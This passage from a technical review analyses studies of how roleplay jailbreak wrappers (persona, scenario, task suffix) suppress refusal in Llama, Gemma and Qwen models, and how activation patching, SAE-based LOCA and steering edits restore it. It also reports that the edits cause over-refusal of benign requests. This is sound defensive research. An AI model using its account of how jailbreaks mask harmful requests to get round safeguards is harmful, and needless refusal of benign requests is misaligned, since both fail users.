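| Component removed | Military, block 12 | Military, block 13 | Red-team, block 12 | Red-team, block 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | −31.0 | −91.1 | −24.8 | −70.9 |
| Task suffix | +3.5 | −17.4 | −39.5 | −64.0 |

Moving the scenario edit by one block nearly triples its effect, and the average of −54.5 points is far from all four results. This may be because attention in block 13 reads the scenario again and undoes part of an edit made after block 12. The vectors at the two blocks may also differ in length, which would make edits of the same strength different in size.

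Other models have different patterns. In Gemma, the scenario edit worked almost equally well at both blocks, but the effect of the suffix edit depended on the wrapper. It lowered HC by about 70 points with the red-team wrapper, but with the military one it raised HC by 11.2 points at one block and lowered it by 1.9 at the other. In Qwen3 with the military wrapper, the suffix edit worked only at block 17 (−63.6 points, against +4.7 at block 19), while the scenario edit worked mainly at block 19 (−45.3, against −5.4 at block 17), so the ranking of the two components depends on which block is edited.

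### Why an edit's effect is not a component's share

In Llama with the red-team wrapper, HC on the SU prompt was 71.7%. The scenario edit at block 13 lowered it by 70.9 points and the suffix edit by 64.0, so either edit alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers. The two reductions add up to 135 points, almost twice the starting HC, so they cannot be each component's share of it.

An edit can also have a larger effect than taking the component out of the prompt. Normalised recovery makes this comparison:

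$$R = \frac{H_{\text{edited}} - H_{\text{recipient}}}{H_{\text{donor}} - H_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Here the score uses $H$, the HC rate, instead of Wang and colleagues' logit difference, so a score of 1 means the edit changed the HC rate by as much as removing the component's text did. For a mean-shift edit, the "donor" is the construction without the component, although the edit doesn't copy any individual state from it.

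Chowdhury and colleagues do not report recovery, but their tables contain the figures needed to calculate it for the persona, with PSU as the recipient and SU as the donor. HC and its changes are in percentage points. Each of the last two columns gives two values, one for each edited block.

| Model and wrapper | HC in PSU | HC in SU | Change after edit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, red-team | 82.2 | 71.7 | −1.9, −8.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
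| Llama, military | 89.9 | 91.5 | −2.3, −1.9 | −1.4, −1.2 |
| Gemma, red-team | 93.0 | 82.9 | −13.6, −29.8 | 1.3, 3.0 |
| Gemma, military | 79.5 | 65.9 | −5.0, −15.9 | 0.4, 1.2 |

In Gemma with the red-team wrapper, deleting the persona from the prompt lowers HC by about 10 points, but one of the edits lowers it by 30. That is a recovery of 3, so recovery here can't be read as the share of the persona's effect that the edit found. The edit probably overshoots because its strength of 4 moves the average state far beyond its position in SU.

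Recovery scores can legitimately fall below 0 or above 1. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) notes this for a version of the score that it computes for each example and then averages. That version doesn't work for HC labels, because the donor and recipient answers to a request often have the same label, which makes the denominator zero. The experimenter therefore has to compute recovery from the overall rates.

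A small denominator can make a percentage recovery score meaningless. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) leaves the measure out of its main figures for this reason. In Llama with the military wrapper, PSU and SU differ by only four requests out of 258, so the large negative scores reflect this small gap more than the effect of the edit.

Even at strength 1, the effect would not be a share. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a patching effect includes interactions between the patched part and the rest of the model. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, so a strong edit is especially likely to include them. They become negligible only if the model is close to linear between the two sets of activations.

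HC labels also distort the results, because the same internal shift can change many labels or none, depending on how close the requests were to the threshold for a harmful answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend using at least one continuous measure alongside discrete ones.

Some of an edit's effect may be unrelated to the component it targets. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports an early version of the mean-shift edit, which subtracted the average change caused by one type of jailbreak from the states of prompts that had already succeeded. Each vector also stopped most jailbreaks of other types, leaving on average no more than 14% working. Random vectors of the same length left 57–71% working, so noise alone stopped about a third of them, sometimes by making the model produce broken answers. A component study therefore needs both a random vector of equal length and a different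 component's vector as controls, applied at the same block and strength.

A strong edit can also create a state that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that mean-difference edits and other common methods shift states away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later computation, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't use on real inputs, and the edit would then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

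Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four models. Measuring how far an edited state lay from natural ones did little to identify the edits that had worked through these pathways, and on a pronoun task two common distance measures did worse than chance. The problem seems rare in ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when one specially trained type of edit succeeded on a grammar task, the success depended on unusual later activity about 30% of the time. None of these tests involved refusal, so the size of the risk for roleplay edits is unknown.

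### Explaining one jailbreak at a time with LOCA

Kumar and Ahuja's finer-grained method, LOCA (short for "local, causal"), looks for a small set of changes that would make a model refuse one particular jailbreak. The donor is the plain request, which the model refuses, and the recipient is the jailbreak that succeeded. LOCA can patch any token in the user's message or the template after it, and changes each state along only one direction at a time.

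The directions come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's states from a long list of directions, using only a few for each state:

$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here $x$ is the original state, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt one, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. The vector $f$, which is mostly zeros, gives the strength of each feature, and $W_d$ contains one direction per feature. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For example, one feature might be active on requests for computer code.

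LOCA works on one block at a time, in four steps:

1. It matches the tokens of the two prompts. The template tokens after the message correspond exactly. For the message itself, LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until it is as long as the jailbreak.
2. It scores every combination of token and feature by how much a patch there should bring the model's first-token prediction closer to its prediction for the plain request.
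3. It patches the combination with the best score.
4. It recalculates the scores with that patch in place, and repeats.

The patch in step 3 replaces only the part of the state along the chosen direction. For a feature direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - v v^{\top} h_j + v v^{\top} h_o,$$

where $h_j$ is the jailbreak's state and $h_o$ is the matched state from the plain request.

Trying every possible patch would take far too many runs, so the score in step 2 is a first-order approximation:

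$$d(i, v) = \Big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^{\top} v\Big] \Big[(h_{o,M(i)} - h_{j,i})^{\top} v\Big].$$

The distributions $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the first-token predictions for the plain request and the jailbreak, and $M(i)$ is the token matched to token $i$. The first bracket is the slope, which measures how fast the KL divergence changes as the state moves along $v$. The second is how far the patch would move the state along $v$. Multiplying them gives the predicted change, so a slope of −2 and a distance of 1.5 give −3. LOCA picks the patch with the most negative score. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.81 in Llama, and the errors were largest in the earliest block tested.

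In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal after an average of 6 to 8 changes in the early blocks. It needed about 9 changes in Gemma-3-27B, 10 in Qwen3-8B and 12 in Gemma-2-2B, and it worked reliably in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B only in later blocks. A response counted as a refusal if its first token matched the model's first token for the plain request, a test with the weaknesses already described.

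Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods, by Lee and colleagues (2025) and Yeo and colleagues (2025), which usually failed even after 20 changes. Both methods average the slope over tokens and choose all changes at once. This may explain why they did worse, since versions of LOCA without token-specific slopes or without recalculation also did worse. But the earlier methods were built to find features that influence refusal in general, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to explain single prompts.

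LOCA finds a small set of changes, but it may not be the smallest, because LOCA picks the best next change at each step and never tests every smaller set. The edited states may also be less natural than states copied whole. Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates from two natural states can produce an unnatural one. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc.

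LOCA worked just as well in Llama when Kumar and Ahuja matched the message tokens at random. They suggest that most tokens of the plain request carry similar safety-related information, so any of them can serve as the donor. If so, a successful patch doesn't show that a particular word in the jailbreak displaced the meaning of a particular word in the request.

### The LOCA case study

Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA to an AutoDAN prompt that told Llama it was in a privileged operating mode and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at block 11 were enough. Strengthening a feature that is normally active at the template's "assistant" token after harmful requests lowered the KL divergence to 0.77. Weakening a feature at a punctuation token that is normally active on requests for code lowered it to 0.04. They conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed a signal of harm and made the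 request resemble a harmless coding task.

This is a plausible account, and the first change is at one of the assistant-start tokens that Chowdhury and colleagues edited. For the same prompt, the changes at block 3 were much harder to interpret. LOCA made five there, to features that were active on text with no clear pattern, on website notices such as cookie messages, and on descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, whereas one would expect weakening it to restore refusal. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. The patches at block 3 restored refusal, but they don't give an understandable reason why the jailbreak worked.

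### One prompt or an average over many

A mean-shift edit estimates how a component typically changes the model's state, and the experimenter can test that estimate on new requests. The edit can miss effects that vary between requests. LOCA can find those effects, but it searches each prompt separately for whatever restores refusal, so one success is weak evidence of how common the cause is.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selects features by comparing many harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 25 features were all weaker with the jailbreak. In the LOCA case study, the jailbreak also weakened the harm-related feature, but it strengthened the feature for code requests. The code-request feature may have mattered only for that prompt, or its interpretation may be wrong, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

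*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) warns that methods limited to the features active on a prompt can miss safety features that a jailbreak has silenced. LOCA compares the jailbreak with the plain request, so it can still find these features if the plain request activates them.

LOCA, as Kumar and Ahuja use it, does not separate the effects of the persona, scenario and suffix, since the jailbreak adds the whole wrapper to the plain request at once. Counting the selected tokens in each part would not solve this, because a token's state also reflects earlier text, and in the middle blocks LOCA mostly selects punctuation and template tokens.

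Patching from U into SU would isolate the effect of the scenario for requests that the model refuses in U but not in SU. If the same few features came up for many of these requests, an experimenter could combine them into one edit and test it on requests not used in the search.

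## Narrowing the effect to attention heads and MLPs

The state after block 15 contains the output of every module up to that point, so copying it can restore refusal without showing which module mattered. Chowdhury and colleagues narrowed the search in Llama-3.1-8B by copying smaller and smaller parts of the donor run, mainly for U → SU and S → SU with the red-team wrapper.

### From whole states to groups of heads

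The search had four steps, each of which copied values at all the assistant-start tokens.

1. They copied the whole residual stream after one block at a time. This gave them eight candidate blocks: 10 to 15, 27 and 28, counting from zero.
2. In each candidate block, they copied only what the attention module or the MLP was about to add to the residual stream. Whatever earlier blocks had added stayed as it was in the recipient run.
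3. Where copying an attention output changed the responses, they copied the output of one head at a time, before the module combines its heads.
4. They copied three influential heads together and compared the result with the best single head, the whole attention module and random groups of three heads.

The table gives the results of the second step on 128 development requests. Each value is the change in HC, in percentage points, after replacing one module's output in the SU run with the same module's output from the run without the component.

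| Block | Scenario removed, attention | Scenario removed, MLP | Suffix removed, attention | Suffix removed, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20.3 | −5.5 | −16.4 | −33.6 |
| 11 | +17.2 | +7.0 | +13.3 | 0.0 |
| 12 | −23.4 | +30.5 | −25.8 | +28.1 |
| 13 | −11.7 | −23.4 | +24.2 | −6.2 |
| 14 | −23.4 | +3.1 | +14.1 | +30.5 |
| 15 | −35.9 | +3.9 | +23.4 | +19.5 |
| 27 | −2.3 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| 28 | +1.6 | +8.6 | +7.0 | +10.2 |

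Many of the changes in HC are positive. For example, removing the scenario's effect on the block-12 MLP raises HC by 30.5 points, which suggests that this MLP's response to the scenario works against compliance. The eight reductions in the scenario columns add up to 146 points, which is more than HC can fall.

Single effects don't add up because the later blocks are not linear. If patching site A changes its output by $\delta_A$ and patching site B changes its output by $\delta_B$, the joint effect on a smooth score is, to second order,

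$$\Delta_{AB} \approx \Delta_A + \Delta_B + \delta_A^{\top} H_{AB}\, \delta_B,$$

where $H_{AB}$ describes how much the effect of changing one site depends on the other. Patching the sites one at a time reveals nothing about this last term, so researchers have to measure joint effects directly.

On 32 development requests, separately copying the strongest scenario heads in block 15 lowered HC by 46.9 points (head 7), 31.2 (head 5) and 18.8 (head 4). Copying all three together lowered HC by 81.2 points, less than the sum of their separate effects, 96.9. For the suffix, copying heads 13, 22 and 4 in block 12 lowered HC by 34.4, 31.2 and 28.1 points separately and by 59.4 together.

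Each group had a larger effect than the attention module that contains it, which lowered HC by 50.0 points in both cases. The other 29 heads in the block must therefore have had the opposite effect on balance. This means the search can miss heads with large effects. If the effects of the heads in a module almost cancel out, copying the whole module changes very little, and step 3 never tests the heads.

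The 32-request results are useful for ranking sites but exaggerate their effects. Copying the block-10 MLP lowered HC by 65.6 points on those requests but by 33.6 on the full 128. Chowdhury and colleagues had chosen the 32 requests by their unedited responses, which probably explains the difference. The ranking is also rough, since a 3.1-point difference between two suffix heads corresponds to one request. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* tested how stable such rankings are by resampling 256 prompt pairs. The average correlation with the original ranking was 0.93 in one Gemma model but 0.39 in another, where many components had similar effects.

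The choice of runs matters as much as the choice of sites. When Chowdhury and colleagues copied activations from the plain request into the full wrapper, patching attention in block 12 lowered HC by 46.1 points, while patching attention in block 15 raised it by 2.3. A search based on that comparison would have missed block 15, which has the largest scenario effect.

### Screening many sites with gradients

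Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. Patching each of them on 128 requests would require about 135,000 edited answers. Testing two modules in each of eight blocks required only 2,048 edited answers per addition, but this could not detect effects outside those blocks.

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the sites at once. If $a$ is an activation in the recipient run, $a'$ is the matching one in the donor run, and $M$ is a score such as the logit difference between a refusal token and a compliant one, the estimate is

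$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a).$$

This approximation multiplies a slope by a distance, and LOCA uses the same one to rank its patches. It takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the slopes for every site. The score has to be differentiable, which rules out a judge's label, so in practice the method usually relies on a first-token measure and has the same weaknesses as that measure.

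*Beyond Shallow Alignment* searched for refusal circuits, the sets of components that produce refusals, in three base models fine-tuned with three safety-training methods. It patched between harmful and harmless prompts, starting with exact patching of whole layers. It then used attribution patching to rank the heads in the top five layers, and finally patched the top five heads and the MLPs exactly. The last step matters because the estimated and measured effects had opposite signs for many MLPs, especially in models trained to reason about safety before answering.

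*Beyond Shallow Alignment* interprets the widespread sign flips as evidence that training changed how MLPs interact with refusal. They could also be approximation errors. The slope describes very small changes, while a patch can be large enough for the score to curve along the way. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives,

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

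If the first term is +1 and the second is −2, attribution patching reports +1 for a component whose true effect is about −1.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to the network after the patched component, not to the component itself. Their reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first, which is 2 in this example. A score of around 1 is already enough for curvature to change the sign. They suggest screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those with a high score. In one GPT-2 task, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the compute.

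The errors can be large in Llama-3.1-8B, the model used for the roleplay study. For its five most influential components, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on two simple tasks and 53% on recalling facts. Zhang and Wang's best correction reduced it to 3.5% and 6.5% on the simple tasks, but only to 48.7% on facts. The errors could well be larger when adding a scenario, because that changes much more of the prompt than the single word or token that differed in their prompts.

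Attribution patching can also miss a site entirely. *AtP* (2024) found many such false negatives among queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to. When nearly all of a head's attention is on one token, a small change makes almost no difference, so the slope is close to zero even if a full patch would redirect the attention. The proposed fix recalculates the attention weights exactly and approximates only the later steps. The problem may be less serious for patches to whole states, which kept 90% of their effect in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) when the attention weights were frozen.

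Exact patches on a small sample of components can improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors on the same prompt tend to share a sign, so they shifted all the untested estimates by the median error in the sample. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same compute on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. They caution that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful account of components patched together. Attribution patching can't estimate interactions between components, because it predicts a group's effect by adding up its predictions for the members.

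### Results on the reserved requests

Chowdhury and colleagues used exact patching throughout. They fixed the selected sites and tested them on 258 reserved requests, with these changes in HC:

| Component removed | Output copied | Change in HC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, from SU | Block-15 heads 4, 5 and 7 | −56.2 (−62.6 to −49.6) |
| Scenario, from SU | All block-15 attention | −37.2 (−43.2 to −31.1) |
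| Scenario, from SU | Block-13 MLP | −23.3 (−28.7 to −18.1) |
| Task suffix, from SU | Block-10 MLP | −33.3 (−39.3 to −27.5) |
| Task suffix, from SU | Block-12 heads 4, 13 and 22 | −29.5 (−35.3 to −23.8) |
| Task suffix, from SU | All block-12 attention | −23.6 (−29.6 to −18.2) |
| Persona, from PSU | All block-12 attention | −2.3 (−4.7 to −0.4) |
| Persona, from PSU | All block-15 attention | +0.4 (−0.8 to +1.6) |

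The largest scenario effect comes from attention in block 15, and the largest suffix effect from an MLP five blocks earlier.

The effects of the suffix MLP and the suffix heads overlap. On 32 of the checking requests, a separate set used to test the fixed sites, the MLP lowered HC by 40.6 points, the heads by 34.4, and both together by 53.1, which is less than the sum of their separate effects.

Patching the persona sites had almost no effect in this direction. Patching a third site, the block-15 MLP, raised HC by 1.2 points and left the refusal rate unchanged. There was little persona effect to locate, since deleting the persona's text lowers Llama's HC by only about 10 points with this wrapper.

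### What random heads do

For each selected group of heads, Chowdhury and colleagues drew three random groups of the same size from the same block. The table gives the change in HC on the reserved requests when they copied each group's outputs from the run without the component. The letter labels were added for this report.

| Heads copied | Scenario removed (block 15) | Suffix removed (block 12) |
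|---|---|---|
| Selected group | −56.2 | −29.5 |
| Random group A | −37.2 | +14.3 |
| Random group B | +0.4 | +14.3 |
| Random group C | +16.3 | +4.3 |

Group A is missing from the paper's main plots and appears in a separate table. For the scenario, it happened to include head 7, the strongest of the selected heads. Such overlap is not surprising, because about a quarter of all random groups of three would contain at least one of the three selected heads. (The −37.2 also happens to equal the result for the whole attention module.)

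Group A, which combines head 7 from the selected group with two arbitrary heads, produced about two thirds of the selected group's reduction. On the 32 development requests, head 7 alone lowered HC by 46.9 points, and group A lowered it by 53.1. Head 7 may therefore account for much of the selected group's effect, although the paper gives no result for head 7 alone on the reserved requests.

The other five random groups left HC unchanged or raised it, so the reductions of 56.2 and 29.5 points differ from those results in direction as well as size. The increases also help explain why copying the selected heads lowers HC more than copying their whole module, which includes other heads that raise HC.

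Three random groups are still very few, because even a selected group that was nothing special would have a one-in-four chance of producing a larger reduction than all three. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 random groups per block, which would be feasible at this scale.

Random groups of heads moved HC by 14 to 16 points, with intervals that exclude zero (12.0 to 20.9 for scenario group C). Such an interval shows that copying the heads changes the responses, but not that the heads have a special connection to the component. So a change of 5 to 15 points at a selected site is weak evidence that the search has found the right place. The MLPs have no random controls, and other MLPs in the development screen moved HC by up to 30 points in the opposite direction. The −33.3 for the suffix MLP shows a real influence on the responses, but it is hard to say how unusual that influence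 is.

### Removal and insertion

When Chowdhury and colleagues inserted the outputs of the three scenario heads into U, HC rose by 20.5 points (15.8 to 25.3), much less than the 56.2-point reduction from removing them. Inserting the suffix heads' outputs into S raised HC by only 1.2 points (−0.8 to 3.5).

With a persona in the prompt, the asymmetry reverses. They tested three sites both with and without one:

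| Site | Removal, no persona | Insertion, no persona | Removal, with persona | Insertion, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, block-15 attention | −37.2 | +10.9 | −8.5 | +24.4 |
| Scenario, block-13 MLP | −23.3 | +7.0 | −5.4 | +26.7 |
| Task suffix, block-10 MLP | −33.3 | +10.9 | −11.2 | +28.7 |

Without a persona, the component's effects at several sites may all be necessary, as in an AND gate, while with a persona any one of them may be enough, as in an OR gate. This fits the behavioural interactions, since scenario and suffix reinforce each other strongly only when there is no persona. But Chowdhury and colleagues did not test this interpretation, and a simpler explanation is that some prompts start too close to 0% or 100% for an edit to show its full effect.

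The simplest form of that explanation fails. In the mean-shift experiments, Llama's HC was 71.7% in SU and 82.2% in PSU. If the rates were similar here, HC had more room to fall with the persona than without it, but it fell less.

A subtler version is that many requests are too far from the threshold for a moderate push to change the response. Odds give a rough check, as with the behavioural interactions. Removing the scenario heads' effect lowers HC from about 71.7% to 15.5%, which divides the odds of a harmful answer by 14. The equivalent figure for insertion depends on Llama's HC in U and S, which the paper's tables don't give. The next table uses two guesses, the three-model averages (26.4% for U and 19.3% for S) and Llama's 4.5% on plain AdvBench requests.

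| Site | Removal divides the odds by | Insertion multiplies them by, from the averages | Insertion multiplies them by, from 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario heads | 14 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Suffix MLP | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Suffix heads | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

If HC starts at 4.5%, the asymmetry nearly disappears for the suffix MLP and shrinks considerably for the scenario heads. It remains for the suffix heads. A floor effect is unlikely to explain this, because inserting the whole block-12 attention output into the same S prompts raised HC by 14.7 points, and inserting random group C raised it by 11.2.

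With the persona, refusal is the more useful outcome because Llama almost never refuses the full wrapper (2.9% of the time on AdvBench, averaged over the four wrappers). Removing the suffix MLP's effect raises refusal by 15.1 points from that rate, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 7. Inserting it into PS lowers refusal by 30.6 points, which would divide the odds by about 7 if Llama refused around 39% of PS prompts. That rate is plausible but unreported. The effects on HC can't be matched in this way, because an odds change as large as the one from removal could raise HC by at most 16 points from any starting rate, and insertion raised it by 28.7.

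Floor and ceiling effects could therefore account for much of the pattern, though probably not all of it. The double-removal test for backup heads could help separate the two explanations if it used the logit difference as its score. If the sites are redundant, removing them together should shift the score by more than the sum of the separate shifts. If the model is merely far from its threshold, the shifts should roughly add up, and removal and insertion should have effects of about the same size.

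## Checking the result on new requests, prompts and models

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the sites that matter in Llama-3.1-8B by picking the heads and MLPs with the largest measured effects. The largest of many noisy measurements tend to be too high by chance, so researchers have to measure the chosen sites again on requests they didn't use to choose them. They also need to check whether the effect depends on a particular wrapper, model or way of defining the components.

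### Discovery, checking and reserved requests

Chowdhury and colleagues divided the AdvBench requests into three sets. They used 128 development requests to compute the mean-shift vectors, choose the blocks and strengths, and rank the heads and MLPs. They then kept these choices fixed and measured the effects on 128 checking requests and 258 reserved ones. For six sites, the table compares results on the 32 development requests used for the final ranking with results on the reserved set. Each value is the change in HC, in percentage points, after copying the site's output from a run without the component.

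| Site | Discovery (32) | Checking (128) | Reserved (258) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, block-15 heads 4, 5 and 7 | −81.2 | −55.5 | −56.2 |
| Scenario, block-15 attention | −50.0 | −43.0 | −37.2 |
| Scenario, block-13 MLP | −34.4 | −18.0 | −23.3 |
| Task suffix, block-10 MLP | −65.6 | −33.6 | −33.3 |
| Task suffix, block-12 heads 4, 13 and 22 | −59.4 | −27.3 | −29.5 |
| Task suffix, block-12 attention | −50.0 | −18.8 | −23.6 |

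All six effects shrink after discovery, four of them by about half or more. None changes by more than 6 points from the checking set to the reserved set.

The uncertainty around such figures depends on what counts as one observation. The mean-shift averages combine four answers per request (two wrappers and two blocks), so 258 requests give 1,032 pairs of edited and unedited answers. A request that is easy to refuse will tend to be easy in all four conditions, so the pairs aren't independent. If each request contributes $m$ answers, and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the standard error is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

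$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With four answers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 1.6.

Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this error by resampling whole request families, which keeps all of a family's answers together. Requests with identical harmful or benign text belong to the same family. The 258 reserved requests form 257 families, so keeping each request's four conditions together matters much more than grouping the duplicates.

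### When the reserved requests are not new

A reserved set protects against selection only if the researchers haven't already learned from it. Of the 258 reserved requests, 230 had appeared in earlier analyses in the same project, so 28 were new.

In the August 2026 version of the study, the evaluation requests were not fully held out. The study split requests into development and evaluation halves by a fixed rule based on their ID numbers, and computed its directions only from the development half. But it chose the ranges of blocks to search from repair and ablation sweeps over all requests with a reversed refusal, including the evaluation requests. The blocks that the October version uses for its mean-shift edits in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 all fall within those ranges.

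This kind of exposure doesn't put the reserved requests into the vectors, but it can influence which blocks, wrappers and comparisons the researchers choose to pursue. That might add a few points to an effect, though it is unlikely to produce one of 56 points.

The 28 new requests are too few to establish much by themselves. The interval for the scenario heads is about 6.5 points either side of the estimate with 258 requests, and would widen to about 20 points with 28. A repeat of the 56-point reduction would still be clear, but most of the smaller effects would be hard to distinguish from zero. A new benchmark would be a better test, especially because the mean-shift and head experiments in the October version all use AdvBench.

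### Differences that can pass for a component's effect

The original wrapped prompts lacked the system message that the plain prompts had. This difference can't explain the main behavioural results, because the eight-construction study keeps the message fixed. In the harmful–benign contrasts, a general effect of the message cancels out, because both the harmful and benign wrapped prompts lack it. The effect would not cancel if the message made the model respond more strongly to harm in particular.

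If the benign counterpart of a harmful request is actually harmful too, the contrast between them shrinks, and a correct refusal looks like a side effect. The two faulty AdvBench pairs could shift a rate measured over 258 requests by at most 0.8 percentage points.

The main mean-shift test covers five additions in four models, which gives 20 averages, each with a 95% interval that isn't adjusted for multiple comparisons. If none of the edits had any effect, at least one of 20 independent intervals would exclude zero 64% of the time. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by 20, which makes each interval about 1.5 times as wide. The intervals for all eight effects without a persona would still exclude zero, but those for two small effects of the suffix edit with a persona (−4.1 points in Qwen2.5 and +2.6 in Qwen3) no longer would.

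### Side effects on benign requests

An edit could eliminate harmful compliance by making a model refuse everything, so Chowdhury and colleagues applied the same mean-shift edits to the matched benign requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model refused before and after the edit, with no persona in the prompt.

| Model | Before | After the scenario edit | After the suffix edit |
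|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 33.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.2 | 88.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.9 |

The scenario edit raised refusal of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In Gemma, the edit therefore pushes the model towards refusal almost regardless of the request.

Llama's average combines very different results from blocks 12 and 13. At block 12, the scenario edit had a moderate effect on HC and raised benign refusal by about 1 point or less. At block 13, it stopped nearly all the harmful answers but raised benign refusal by 65.5 points with the military wrapper and 67.1 with the red-team one. The suffix edit was more selective at block 13 with the red-team wrapper, lowering HC by 64.0 points and raising benign refusal by only 4.3.

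An answer labeled a refusal can still be useful to the user. In Gemma with the military wrapper, the scenario edit at block 21 raised the refusal rate on benign requests by 98.4 points, but it also raised the share of answers rated useful by 34.1 points, so at least 32.5% of the edited answers received both labels. Perhaps Gemma declined the roleplay's instructions and then helped with the harmless topic.

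Some of the refusals also replaced questionable answers. Before the scenario edit, the judge labelled 32.2% of Gemma's answers to benign requests as harmful compliance, meaning that they contained unsafe material the request did not call for. After the edit, this fell to 0.6%. Chowdhury and colleagues could not tell from the counts whether the wrapper had drawn the model into unsafe content or the judge had mislabelled ambiguous text.

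Copying the outputs of the three scenario heads had almost no effect on how often Llama refused benign requests, which went from 0.4% to 0.8%. The share of useful answers stayed at 14.3%, but this shows little about whether the edit preserves useful help, because so few answers were useful to begin with and the judge marked 57.4% as disrupted. The refusal result is more informative because the rate could have risen by almost 100 percentage points.

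The two tests use different donors, so they don't establish that editing heads is more precise than shifting the whole state. A patch into a benign run copies from the same benign request without the scenario, and Llama refused only 0.8% of these scenario-free requests. The mean-shift vector comes from harmful requests, which models often refuse without the scenario. A fairer comparison would copy head outputs from harmful runs into benign ones.

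### Collateral damage in PatchBench

*PatchBench* measures the side effects of edits intended as repairs. For each of eight models, Canesse and colleagues collected 50 harmful prompts that had produced usable harmful answers from that model. For each prompt, another language model wrote 29 similar prompts, called neighbours. Nineteen are harmful rewordings, translations or misspellings. Five are harmless requests with the same structure, and five reuse the harmful words in a harmless context.

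The benchmark has two scores. Harmful-neighbour correction is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original, that the edited model refuses. Benign-neighbour preservation is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse, and a fall in this score measures the collateral damage.

Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. AST adds a refusal direction on every prompt, while CAST adds it only when the prompt resembles known unsafe ones. AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt, and AlphaSteer learns an edit that should vanish on harmless prompts. The table gives averages over the four models. The last column is the change in accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and was calculated from the published results.

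| Method | Harmful correction (%) | Benign preservation (%) | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.4 | 98.4 | – |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | −6.0 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 | −1.3 |
| AST | 90.2 | 51.5 | −16.5 |

General benchmarks such as MMLU can miss much of the damage an edit does because they contain few prompts close to the harmful ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points, but benign preservation fell from 97.1% to 70.8%.

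The type of damage also varies. With AlphaSteer, Llama rarely refused harmless prompts that reused harmful words, but it often refused those with the same structure as the harmful prompt. The matched benign requests in the roleplay study resemble the second kind. It would be useful to add harmless requests that contain alarming words, since an edit could pass one test and fail the other.

The ranking of methods was different on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model. The trade-off between correction and preservation remained, with AlphaSteer scoring highest on correction (79.7%) and lowest on preservation (74.8%). AST had caused the most damage in the smaller models but caused little in this one, scoring 62.5% on correction and 94.5% on preservation.

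The automated scorer agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 responses. It counts only refusals, so it scores a vague or broken answer to a harmless request as preserved behaviour. It would not have detected that Llama's answers in the roleplay study were not very useful.

### How the study changed between August and October

Chowdhury and colleagues published versions of their study in August and October 2026. Both versions use the same four wrappers but divide them differently, so comparing them can show how much the conclusions depend on the design.

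The August version defined three contrasts:

- **Complete wrapper:** the full wrapper compared with a version that puts the request last.
- **Scenario framing:** the request inside the scenario compared with the request alone, with the same suffix after both.
- **Persona–scenario interaction:** the persona's effect with the scenario compared with its effect on a request in quotation marks.

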